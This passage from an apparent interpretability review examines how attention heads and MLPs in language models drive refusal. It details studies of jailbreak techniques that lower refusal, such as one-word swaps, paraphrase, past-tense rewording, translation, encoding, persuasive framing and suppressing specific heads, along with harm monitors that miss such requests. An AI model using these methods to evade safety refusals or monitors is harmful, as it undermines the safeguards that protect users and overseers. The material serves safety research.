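Frank's results for Qwen3 8B indicate that refusal does not follow words alone. As described above, prompts with the same politically sensitive keyword scored higher on an internal measure of sensitivity when they were about politics than when they were about tourism. The effect also varied among sensitive subjects. The model refused all eight prompts about Tiananmen Square but only one of the other 112 political prompts.

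Frank then strengthened the sensitivity signal inside the model. At the highest setting, the model refused 75% of the prompts about the internal politics of the Communist Party but none of those about Hong Kong, to which it gave slanted answers. Evidently, either the model was already closer to refusing the prompts about the Party, or it had learned to respond differently to the two subjects. This result concerns political censorship in one model, and models may handle requests for dangerous help differently.

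Zhang and colleagues found that their own measure also depends on context, even though they built it from isolated words. Many *XSTest* prompts contain "kill" in both their harmless and harmful versions. The direction μ still separated the two versions well, with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.998, so it can't simply be detecting the word "kill".

The word ranking was also a poor predictor of how a replacement would affect a particular prompt. The difference in rank score between a word and its synonym was almost unrelated to the fall in refusal, with correlations between −0.05 and +0.16. The shift that the replacement actually caused in that prompt predicted the fall much better, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.80. The ranking helps identify the most influential word, but the size of that word's effect depends on the prompt.

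### Clear requests and borderline ones

Kwon's models refused harmful prompts about as often without trigger words as with them, yet Zhang and colleagues changed refusal by tens of points with one word. Both results make sense if a model weighs words together with the rest of the request and the total determines the chance of refusal. In a simple version,

chance of refusal = 1 / (1 + e^−(request + word))

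where "request" is the push towards refusal from everything else in the prompt and "word" is the push from a single trigger word. With invented values, and a word that always contributes 2, the results are

| Type of request | Push from the request | Refusal without the word | Refusal with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Borderline | −1 | 27% | 73% |
| Clearly harmful | +4 | 98.2% | 99.8% |

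The word has the same influence in every row but changes the outcome much more often for the borderline request. Words would therefore appear to hardly matter in a test of only clearly harmful requests, but to matter a great deal in a test of only borderline ones.

The insertion results fit this pattern reasonably well. Adding a harm word at the end raised refusal from 22% to 59% in Qwen3.5-4B, but only from 4% to 15% in Phi-4-mini. The odds of refusal (the chance of refusal divided by the chance of an answer) rose by more similar factors, about 5 and 4. Much of the apparent difference between the two models could therefore come from their different starting refusal rates, though the comparison is rough because these are averages over many prompts. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the odds only about doubled, so models do seem to differ in how sensitive they are to words.

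SmolLM2 is harder to explain in this way. It refused about 60% of harmful prompts, so trigger words could have shifted the rate in either direction, but they made little or no difference. One possible reason is that the prompts without listed trigger words still named a harm in other terms. Kwon also compared two different sets of prompts, which is a less sensitive test than changing one word in the same prompt. Alternatively, SmolLM2's refusals may depend less on such words than those of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

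Changing one word can also make models refuse fewer clearly harmful requests. Besides harmless prompts, Zhang and colleagues edited harmful *OR-Bench* prompts that the models had refused. Replacing the most influential word lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points across the eight models. The drop was smallest in Qwen3.5-27B, which had refused 623 of the 655 prompts, and largest in Llama 3.2 3B, which had refused only 474. Roughly this pattern would be expected if fewer of Llama's refusals were clear-cut. But Phi-4-mini had refused 626 and its refusal still fell by 17 points, so a model that refuses nearly every harmful prompt may not keep doing so when the wording changes.

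Some of these edits had again changed the request. On the prompts that both judges considered equivalent to the originals, the refusal rate fell by only 1 to 10 points. The share of answers judged harmful rose by no more than 4 points in any model, so most of the lost refusals didn't become harmful answers. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, no substitute existed that kept the meaning and had no harmful associations. The alarming word in those prompts is also what makes the request harmful, so swapping words can't show whether the model is responding to the word or to the request.

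## Do early heads cause refusal?

The fourth premise of the popular account is that refusal depends on the detection heads. Researchers test this by changing what some heads add to the residual stream and measuring the effect on later components or, less often, on the model's answers. Detection heads influence the later push towards refusal in most of the models tested, but there is much less evidence that early heads alone determine whether a model refuses.

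### From detection heads to refusal heads

When Chu and colleagues zeroed detection heads in six models, the refusal heads' contribution along the refusal direction fell steeply and kept falling as they zeroed more heads. Zeroing the same number of random heads, averaged over ten draws, barely changed this contribution. Zeroing up to 3% of the MLP neurons, starting with the top safety neurons, lowered it even more than zeroing detection heads did.

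The comparison with random heads favors the detection heads, though. A head can affect only what comes after it, and the detection heads are mostly in the early and middle layers, so nearly everything they write can reach the refusal heads. Chu and colleagues drew the random heads from the whole network, so some probably came after many of the refusal heads and couldn't affect those. Random heads from the same layers as the detection heads would have made a fairer comparison.

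Zeroing a head also gives later layers an input they never normally receive. Activation patching avoids this because the replacement comes from a real prompt. For each pair of harmful and neutral prompts, Chu and colleagues swapped only the detection heads' output between the two runs and calculated

share of gap closed = change in refusal-head activity caused by the swap / (activity on the harmful prompt − activity on the neutral prompt)

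Suppose the refusal heads contribute 1.0 on a prompt about poison and 0.2 on the matching prompt about soup, a gap of 0.8. If substituting the early heads' output from the soup prompt into the poison prompt lowers the contribution from 1.0 to 0.76, it closes 30% of the gap. If the reverse substitution raises the contribution from 0.2 to 0.68, it closes 60%. These numbers are invented, but the real results in several models were close to them.

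| Model | Neutral output in a harmful prompt | Harmful output in a neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

The swap was meant to rule out a shared cause. Some earlier component might mark the prompt as harmful and drive the detection heads and the refusal heads separately, so their activity would be correlated even if neither group affected the other. In the patched run, that earlier component still behaves as it does on the harmful prompt, and its own signal still reaches the refusal heads. If the refusal heads become less active, the swapped output must be the reason. Zeroing the detection heads was already some evidence against a shared cause, but its effect could have come from disrupting the model in general.

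In every model, adding the harmful output to a neutral prompt had a larger effect than removing it from a harmful one. If the refusal heads just added up separate contributions, the two effects would be equal. The difference suggests that other routes also carry a harm signal, and that they partly make up for the missing detection heads on a harmful prompt but are inactive on a neutral one. The six heads from the 2023 patching study of Llama 2 7B showed a similar asymmetry.

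Llama 3 8B is the exception, with almost no effect in one direction and a weak one in the other. Its refusal heads also differ much less between harmful and neutral prompts, and Chu and colleagues suggest that detection and refusal are more loosely connected in this model. So when they removed all three groups of components together, the loss of the refusal heads and safety neurons probably caused most of the collapse in this model's safe responses under attack.

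The swap doesn't show that the detection heads' output encodes harmfulness. These heads attend to the one word that differs between the prompts, so their output probably also encodes which word it is. Swapping any heads that carry information about "bomb" forward might have the same effect, even if those heads attend equally to "bomb" and "model". Chu and colleagues don't report swapping other heads for comparison.

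They also say they held all other computation fixed during the swap. If this included the MLPs between the detection heads and the refusal heads, the figures leave out any effect that passes through safety neurons, and the full effect could be larger. Either way, they measured the activity of refusal heads rather than how often the model refused, and a model might refuse just as often with 30% of the gap closed if the remaining 70% is enough to start an apology.

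### Harm words that get no extra attention

Qwen3.5-4B fits this pathway less well. Zhang and colleagues found that it attends no more to an added harm word than to a neutral word in its place. An attention head scores each position by comparing that position's key vector with a query vector from the position it is attending from. With the query held fixed, harm words scored 0.39 lower than neutral words, which by itself would reduce a word's weight relative to other words by about a third.

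They also divided up the shift that a harm word causes at the answer boundary, according to which components added it:

| Component | Share of the shift |
|---|---|
| MLPs | 73% |
| Gated DeltaNet layers | 24% |
| Standard attention | 3% |
| *Standard attention reading the harm word directly* | *1%* |

This model mostly uses Gated DeltaNet layers in place of standard attention. These layers keep a summary of the prompt and update it with each token. Nearly all of the shift came from layer 18 onwards (a relative depth of 0.58 or more).

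These shares show which components write the shift, but not what causes them to write it. The MLPs may be amplifying a small difference that other layers brought to the boundary, so attention could still be essential despite the 1% figure.

The information that reaches the boundary affects refusal. In all eight models they studied, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the harm-word direction, at 1.5 times its normal strength, from the last two positions before the answer. This undid between 41% (Llama 3.2 3B) and 92% (Qwen3.5-0.8B and Phi-4-mini) of the rise in refusals caused by adding a harm word. In a similar test on Qwen3.5-4B, nearly all the effect came from the last position.

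Information about the word could also reach the answer boundary in stages. A head at the marker that ends the user's turn could copy it from "bomb", and a later head at the answer boundary could copy it from the marker. The breakdown would then show almost no direct reading of the word, even though the information came from it.

Such a relay is plausible because Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal at the last token of the request and the refusal signal at the last template token. In Llama 3 8B, adding the harmfulness direction caused the most refusals at layer 9, and adding the refusal direction caused the most at layer 11. The two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2 7B, so something between the two positions would have to convert the harmfulness signal into the refusal signal rather than copy it.

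A relay could reconcile the 1% figure with the pathway that Chu and colleagues describe. But it doesn't explain the lack of extra attention, because Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the end-of-turn marker, which is itself an intermediate position. The lack of extra attention would still need one of the earlier explanations, such as a few selective heads hidden in the total.

Chu and colleagues found detection heads in six models, all of which use standard attention throughout. The prompts also differed, so both sets of results could be correct for the models and prompts tested. To check for a relay, one could block attention to the harm word from one position at a time and count how often the model still refuses.

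### Harm signals that lower attention

Harmful context can also affect a model by making heads attend less. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, where they work. The model correctly answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance level.

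The model still seemed to represent which answer was right. The researchers tracked features, directions in the model's activations that each respond to a recognizable kind of content. In about 93% of cases, a feature for correct answers was still more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one. But the heads that normally attend to the correct option and carry it forward no longer did so reliably.

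They traced the problem to the queries and keys of those heads. In simplified form, the attention score for an option is

score = (query: an answer is needed) · (key: this is correct) + (query: refuse) · (key: this is harmful)

The first product is positive and draws attention to the correct option, while the second is negative and pushes attention away from it. The second product was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. When it is negative enough, the head attends about equally to both options, or more to the wrong one.

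Weakening the single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and weakening it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well. Weakening the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably help, although strengthening it on the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that many layers contribute to the assessment of harm before it activates the refusal feature, which would make the harm signal harder to remove than the refusal signal.

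The detection score D would miss these heads because it selects heads with extra attention to harmful content. The order of events also differs from the popular account, because a refusal signal is already present when the middle-layer heads operate, and it changes where they attend.

Goel and colleagues present these results as preliminary, and a wrong answer is not an open refusal. However, they found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms and when a user asked for help with a fake invoice. Claude usually declines to diagnose the symptoms, and it offered to make a template for a legitimate invoice instead. The harmful statements did not affect the version of the model without post-training, which scored 100%.

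### Where the push towards refusal appears

The measure by which Weng and colleagues traced most of the push towards refusal to late MLPs starts with a refusal score for the residual stream h at the position before the answer:

refusal score(h) = log Σ exp(z(r)) − log Σ exp(z(c))

Here z is the score each possible next token would get if h were the output of the final layer. The first sum covers tokens r that begin refusals, and the second covers tokens c that begin compliant answers. The result is the logarithm of the odds of a refusal token against a compliance token. For each attention or MLP update, they then calculate

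writing score = refusal score after the update − refusal score before it

harm-selective writing = average writing score on harmful prompts − average writing score on harmless prompts

Suppose that on harmful prompts, a late MLP update raises the total probability of refusal tokens from 0.30 to 0.60 and lowers that of compliance tokens from 0.10 to 0.05. The odds of refusal over compliance rise from 3 to 12, so the MLP's writing score is log 12 − log 3 = 1.39. If its writing score on harmless prompts is 0.20, its harm-selective writing is 1.19.

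In each of the 18 chat models, MLPs did more harm-selective writing than attention when summed over all layers. Post-training concentrated the MLPs' writing near the output. The final quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive writing in base models, close to the 25% that an even spread would give, and 64% in chat models.

The MLPs also offset one another less after post-training. For every unit of push towards refusal, other MLPs pushed 0.78 units the opposite way in base models but only 0.32 in chat models. For attention, this ratio fell from 1.66 to 1.20, so the attention updates in chat models still pushed away from refusal more than towards it. The change in the MLPs was fairly specific to refusal. Their push towards refusal tokens was 4.2 times their push towards comparable sets of other tokens, up from 1.1 times before post-training.

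The timing was similar in six Qwen models that reason before answering. The MLPs wrote little towards refusal at three points during the reasoning, but wrote a great deal just before the answer began.

However, the writing score measures a head's push only once it affects the model's scores for possible next tokens. In early layers, the residual stream is not yet in a form that can be read as next-token scores, so an early head could be decisive and still have a writing score near zero. The measure therefore probably exaggerates the role of late layers, though this bias can't easily explain why their share nearly tripled after post-training.

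Some evidence suggests that refusal is determined before the late MLPs act. Zhao and colleagues found that in early layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, activations at the last template token already grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2 7B, this happened only in later layers. Late MLPs may therefore partly turn an existing signal into the words of a refusal.

Erasing a refusal direction in one layer at a time gives similar hints. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), this had almost no effect on harmful requests at layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B (relative depth 0.22), but it had an effect from layer 20 (0.49) onward. At layer 31 (0.76), it also changed how the model phrased its refusals, from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings that the request was dangerous. Early heads could still contribute to refusal along a different direction that later layers convert into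 the refusal direction.

Studies of model weights disagree about which layers matter for refusal. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights to find which ones transferred refusal. In both model families it studied, these were mainly MLP weights, with layers 8 to 11 standing out. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) used attribution to select the MLP weights most relevant to refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and found them mainly in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer. Early weights may rank highly partly because every later layer depends on them, but the result is a reason not to dismiss early processing.

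The weights for recognizing harm and for refusing also seem to differ. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of weights behind detecting harmful requests, refusing them, explaining the harm and producing harmful answers, and found that the four sets barely overlapped. Removing harm-related weights led models to refuse when asked only to classify a request or explain its risks. Damaging how a model handles harmful content therefore doesn't necessarily make it refuse less.

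### How attention works through later MLPs

Weng and colleagues tested the link between attention and late MLPs with 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. At the answer boundary, they replaced the attention updates in a run of layers with those from the other prompt in the pair. They then repeated the swap while resetting a group of later MLP updates to their original values. Using the refusal score at the end of the network,

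total effect = score after the swap − original score

blocked effect = score after the swap − score after the swap and the reset

If the original score is −4, the swap raises it to +2, and the reset lowers it to −2, then the swap's total effect is 6, and the reset blocks 4 of that, or 67%.

In Gemma 4 12B, the reset blocked 82% of the effect of putting harmful attention updates into harmless prompts and 87% of the effect of the reverse swap. The figures for Qwen3 8B were 65% and 69%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reset blocked 64% of the first effect, and the reverse swap had no clear effect to block. In Qwen3.5 9B, the reset blocked only 19% and 11%.

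The models also wrote full answers in the same experiment, so it measures actual refusals. The table shows how many of 100 prompts each model refused with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused: normally | After the swap | After swap and reset | Harmful prompts answered: normally | After the swap | After swap and reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 | 4 | 22 | 5 |
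| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 | 7 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the first three models, attention from a harmful prompt can cause refusals, and most of that effect disappears when the later MLPs can't respond to it. As with the detection heads, causing refusals was easier than preventing them. Attention from a harmless prompt led Gemma to answer only 18 more of the harmful prompts, and Llama only two more.

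The swap had no such effect in Qwen3.5-9B. This model is from the same family as Qwen3.5-4B, so most of its layers may also lack standard attention. With reasoning on, the swap changed no count by more than two in any of the three models tested. It changed only the position just before the answer, and by then the model had written a chain of reasoning that could also influence its answer.

Resetting late components might undo almost any earlier change, so Weng and colleagues compared resetting MLPs with resetting attention in the same layers, on 50 of the pairs they hadn't used to choose those layers. Resetting MLPs removed 27% of the effect in Llama, 79% in Qwen3 and 83% in Gemma. Resetting attention removed 19% in Gemma and increased the effect in the other two. The effect therefore depends more on the MLPs than on attention in these layers, but no small group of MLPs seems essential. In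 the main experiment, resetting randomly chosen later MLPs still blocked between 30% and 84% of the effect.

The researchers mostly swapped attention in the middle of the network. In the comparison on 50 pairs, they swapped it in layers 10 to 17 of Llama 3.1 8B, 16 to 19 of Qwen3 8B and 24 to 28 of Gemma 4 12B. These ranges start at relative depths of 0.32, 0.46 and 0.51. When they swapped attention one layer at a time in a larger set of models, the effect on the refusal score was clearer in the middle and later layers than in the early ones. Since each swap included every head in a layer, the results can't show how much of the effect came from detection heads.

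### Removing heads and counting refusals

Frank found that knocking out a single gate head weakened most of the later heads he tested in three models. Changes inside a model don't always alter its answers, so to see whether this affected refusal, he removed different groups of heads from Phi-4-mini and had people label its responses to safety prompts. The labelers didn't know which heads he had removed, and the first two agreed on 194 of 198 responses.

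| Heads removed from Phi-4-mini | Responses that were refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate head in layer 13 | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Removing the gate head made almost no difference to the refusal rate, although the sample is too small to rule out a drop of up to about 15 percentage points. Removing ten heads across several layers cut the rate by 76 points. On 15 prompts tested both with and without those ten heads, removing them turned 11 refusals into other responses and caused no new refusals.

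Removing the ten heads also had more effect than removing the group of 26, so the number of heads doesn't explain the drop. But none of the conditions removed ten random heads, and the labels recorded only whether a response was a refusal, so a garbled response would count the same as a helpful one.

Gemma 2 2B was less sensitive, and removing whole groups of heads reduced its refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30. Single heads may matter even less in larger models. Frank found that in each of four pairs of models from the same generation, the strongest single head had a smaller effect on an internal score in the larger model.

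*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also found that single heads had little influence on answers. Patching the most effective heads of a Llama model reversed only 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests, and none of the 15 heads listed reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. All the reversals came from late layers. By contrast, steering the whole residual stream at layer 30 reduced refusals of harmless requests from 55% to about 18%.

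The clearest case of an early head affecting a model's answers is still the one Zhou and colleagues found in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B. But they chose it based on the effect of removing it, not its response to harmful words, so it may not be a detection head.

To test the popular account directly, researchers would remove only the detection heads in the first third of a model and count how often it refuses harmful and harmless requests. They would then compare those counts with the counts after removing random heads from the same layers. Chu and colleagues removed detection heads on their own but measured only refusal-head activity. Frank counted refusals but selected his heads by other criteria.

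## Does rewording get past the detectors?

If early heads trigger refusal by detecting forbidden words, the model should answer a harmful request that avoids those words. Rewording does sometimes turn a refusal into an answer, but that alone doesn't show that the model failed to detect the harm. It may have detected the harm and answered anyway, and only measurements inside the model can show which happened.

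### How often rewording works

Zhang and colleagues found that replacing one well-chosen word can noticeably lower refusal of harmful prompts. Ordinary paraphrase, however, changes little on average. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each with an original version and four alternatives, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it gave usable harmful help.

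| Model | Refused: original | Refused: paraphrase | Refused: Chinese | Harmful answer: original | Harmful answer: paraphrase | Harmful answer: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 88% | 81% | 8% | 7% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 88% | 89% | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 78% | 72% | 15% | 13% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 72% | 59% | 15% | 14% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 79% | 75% | 19% | 14% | 20% |

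Paraphrasing changed the refusal rate by at most 2.4 points in any model. Translation had a larger effect in some models, but fewer refusals didn't always mean more harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate was 13 points lower in Chinese, yet it gave fewer harmful answers. A limit on response length may have cut off some answers before they became harmful.

These averages don't show how individual requests changed. Between 5 and 13% of the requests got a safe response in the original wording and a harmful one in at least one of the four alternatives. Repeating the original wording five times produced no such change in the two models that the researchers checked, so chance doesn't explain it. The models also answered 6 to 18% of harmless *XSTest* prompts in the original wording but refused them in at least one reworded version. This is what one would expect if wording nudges borderline requests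 in either direction.

However, the small average effect of paraphrase doesn't show that models respond to more than specific words, because a paraphrased request about a bomb probably still mentions a bomb or an explosive. All five models are also at least a generation old.

Other studies found similar instability. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4-series models refused more than 94% of prompts, but about a third of the refused prompts got at least one full or partial answer after small changes that kept the meaning. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) found that models also refuse some paraphrases of the same harmless prompt and answer others.

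Heavier rewriting has a much larger effect. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful tasks in literary and scholarly styles and tested them on 31 frontier models. The share of successful attempts rose from 3.8% to between 37 and 65%, depending on the style. But these rewrites also conceal the goal of the request, so they test much more than a model's dependence on particular words.

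### Three explanations for an answered request

When a model answers a reworded request that it would normally refuse, its internal signals should differ according to what went wrong.

| What happens | Harm signal in early layers | Harm signal in later layers | What should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm never registers | As low as for a harmless prompt | As low as for a harmless prompt | Adding a harm signal |
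| Early layers miss the harm, but later ones register it | As low as for a harmless prompt | As high as for a refused prompt | Giving early components their output from the plain request |
| The harm registers, but refusal doesn't follow | As high as for a refused prompt | As high as for a refused prompt | Strengthening the refusal signal |

The popular account requires a reworded prompt to produce a low signal in the early layers. If the signal there is as high as for a refused prompt, the rewording didn't get past the early detectors. The signal can also fall between these cases, for example at half its usual strength.

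It also matters where the harm signal is measured. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that text added after a request can't change the vectors of the request itself, so a harm signal that survives there is partly a consequence of the architecture.

### When the harm doesn't register

A model may show no harm signal because it doesn't understand the request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99% of English requests, but only 10 to 48% of requests in four languages with less training text. Many of their responses in those languages were neither refusals nor useful help, so a low refusal rate can overstate the danger.

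Persuasive framing can also weaken the harm signal in languages that a model understands well. Zhao and colleagues examined disguised requests that three models had answered. At the last token of the user's text, they compared each activation with the averages for harmful and harmless requests:

harm score = average over layers of (similarity to the harmful average − similarity to the harmless average)

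A positive score means the model represents the request as more harmful than harmless. Among answered requests with persuasive framing, the score was positive for 42% in Llama 2 7B, 65% in Llama 3 8B and 75% in Qwen2 7B. Among answered requests with an optimized string of tokens, it was positive for at least 91% in every model. Persuasion therefore often seems to hide the harm, while the optimized strings mostly leave the harm signal in place and prevent refusal in some other way. Because the score averages over layers, it can't show whether a signal was missing early and appeared later.

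*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports more cases in which a model answered a persuasively framed harmful request that neither its internal harm score nor a separate safety classifier flagged. There were 366 for Llama 3 8B, 411 for Gemma 3 12B and 568 for Qwen3 8B. The researchers counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. In a sample of 12 other responses that passed this rule, only three or four fully complied, so the totals probably include many responses that gave little harmful help.

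A low harm score for a persuasively framed request can be correct, because the framing often gives a reason for asking, and some reasons would make the same question legitimate.

### Encoded text and a late signal

Frank's tests with encoded text are the best candidate for a case where a model fails to detect harm at first but detects it later. He encoded harmful prompts for Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B, and politically sensitive ones for Qwen3 8B. He measured how far the activations pointed in the direction that separates sensitive prompts from ordinary ones.

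| Model | Layer measured | Relative depth | Score, plain text | Score, encoded text | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 35 | 1.00 | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 0.52 | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | 0.56 | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% |

The drop in Qwen3 8B is hard to interpret. It comes from the last layer, so it doesn't show that early layers failed to detect anything. Harmless prompts averaged 110.5 in that layer, more than twice the encoded prompts' score. If the model had only failed to detect the sensitive content, the encoded prompts should have scored about the same as harmless ones. Their much lower score may reflect how unusual encoded text is.

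The results for Phi-4-mini fit a late signal better. Encoded prompts scored about the same as harmless ones at layer 13, where the gate head is, but higher in layers 24 to 29. By Frank's measure of necessity, swapping the gate's activation had about 99% less effect on encoded prompts than on plain ones. The reduction was similar in Gemma and about 70% in Qwen.

Frank then replaced the gate's activation in Phi-4-mini on each encoded prompt with its activation on the plain version. The model refused 58 of 120 encoded prompts, up from none. This is the expected result if the gate had failed to detect the harm, but the transplanted activation might make the model refuse harmless encoded prompts too. A program, not human readers, labeled the responses. The same test on Qwen3 8B, with up to ten heads, produced no refusals, but that model rarely refused even the plain prompts.

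Frank leaves open whether the late signal in Phi-4-mini reflects the meaning of the prompt. The models mostly decoded the text or treated it as a puzzle, and the later layers may have been responding to that task. If harmless encoded prompts caused the same late rise, the signal would not be evidence that the model had registered the harm. The gate is at a relative depth of 0.42, so the experiment shows a failure in the middle of the network and doesn't test heads in the first third.

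### Wording that counteracts refusal

Yin and colleagues have the most direct evidence about early heads. When a disguise succeeds, the heads they call compromised, mostly in early layers, contribute less to the refusal direction, while the heads they call safety-aligned, mostly in later layers, contribute more. Of about 10,000 disguised requests, only 176 in Llama 3 8B and 378 in Llama 2 7B succeeded, meaning the model answered them but had refused the plain version.

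To find out which part of the prompt caused this split, they divided each head's score among the tokens it reads:

contribution of token k = a(k) · (v(k) · r − μ) / σ

Here a(k) is the head's attention weight on the token, v(k) is the content the head copies from that token, and r is the refusal direction traced back to that head. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's score on harmless prompts. Since the attention weights add up to one, the contributions add up to the head's total score, measured in standard deviations from the harmless average.

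The words of the original harmful request contributed about equally to both groups of heads, with medians within ±0.15. The surrounding text had a median contribution of about −1.5 in the compromised heads and +1.5 in the safety-aligned ones. The compromised heads therefore scored low because the surrounding text outweighed the harmful request, not because a keyword was missing.

Contributions as small as ±0.15 also suggest that the harmful words had little effect on either group. Extra text can cause this by drawing attention away from those words. Suppose, as an invented example, that a head puts all its attention on a plain request and copies content worth +2. In the disguised version, it puts 10% of its attention on the same words and 90% on surrounding text worth −1.5. The request now contributes +0.2 and the surrounding text −1.35, for a total of −1.15. More than half of this drop comes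 from lost attention, and the rest comes from the content of the added text. An early detector can therefore fail even if it would still recognize the harmful words.

It is less clear that the safety-aligned heads still detect the harmful request, because most of their activity comes from the surrounding text. They might be responding to this text, which disguises the request. Putting the same text around a harmless request would test this. If the heads still responded strongly, that would mean they react to the disguise itself.

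The signal in the middle layers was also weaker than on plain requests, with an average size of 56% of the plain level in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. This average ignores sign, so it counts pushes away from refusal as well as towards it. Suppressing the safety-aligned heads reduced the signal by a further 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3, so other components must supply much of what remains. Even so, the remaining activity distinguishes harmful prompts well enough for researchers to build detectors from it.

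Yin and colleagues also tested whether suppressing the compromised heads could cause the failure. On harmful requests that the models normally refused, they pushed the output of these heads away from refusal. Harmful answers rose from almost none to 99.5% in Llama 3 and 84% in Llama 2, compared with 4% and 10% when they changed the same number of random heads instead. Changing eight heads was enough to produce most of the effect.

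This experiment gives stronger behavioral evidence than any of the removal experiments that a group of mostly early heads affects refusal. But it adds a signal against refusal rather than removing the heads' response to harm. The published formula also doesn't make this signal the same size in every head, so the compromised heads may have received a larger one than the random heads. Yin and colleagues conclude only that suppressing these heads is one way to prevent refusal, and that real disguises may also work in other ways.

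Changing the tense is a simpler example of wording that affects refusal. In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported that many models refused harmful requests written in the present tense but answered them when they were reworded in the past tense. *ASGuard* later looked for the heads involved. It used 100 harmful requests, each with 20 past-tense versions, and compared the requests whose past-tense versions succeeded with those the models refused in both tenses. It then removed the heads that appeared only in the successful cases.

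| Model | Past-tense success rate | After removing the heads | Change in refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 29% | +6 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 41% | +2 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 34% | +3 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 22% | +2 points |

Removing random heads lowered the success rate by only 1 to 2 points. The selected heads therefore seem to work against refusal on past-tense requests, which is the opposite of what a harm detector does. But part of the drop from removing the selected heads may come from a general increase in refusals, since the models also refused difficult but harmless *OR-Bench* prompts more often. Most of the vulnerability remained in every model.

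In Llama 3.1 8B, probes on two of these heads, in layers 10 and 13, could tell past from present tense with 73% and 77% accuracy. The researchers infer that the model detects the harm but treats the request as a question about history, so its refusal mechanism doesn't activate. But the probes tested only for tense, so the same results could occur if the past tense weakened the harm signal itself, which would be reasonable for a question that really is about history.

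### Translated requests

Translation removes every English keyword, so a detector that depends on English words should fail completely. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 88% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, including Russian, Chinese and Japanese, so refusal doesn't require English words. In six low-resource languages, such as Swahili and Khmer, the rate fell to 44%.

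Aziz and colleagues tested whether harmfulness was still detectable in other languages by computing a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages and scoring prompts in the other languages along it. The AUC was above 0.85 in most cases, including some where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Scores can separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly and still fail to produce refusals. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses only when the score is above 5 would not refuse harmful prompts that score below 5, even if they all score higher than every harmless prompt.

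| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUC | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource language | 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Low-resource language | 3, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |

Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed a larger addition. This suggests the model often detects the harm, but too weakly to trigger refusal. The model still answered some prompts after the addition, so a weak signal isn't the whole explanation.

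Balani and Panda (2026) argue in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that separating harmful prompts from plainly harmless ones is too easy a test. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations into nine languages. With everyday instructions as the harmless prompts, the AUC in Qwen2.5 7B was at least 0.977 in every language. With harmless *XSTest* prompts that resemble harmful ones, the AUC stayed at 0.997 in English but fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and 0.56 in Amharic, not far above chance. In these languages, the probe may therefore detect an alarming subject without detecting whether the request is harmful.

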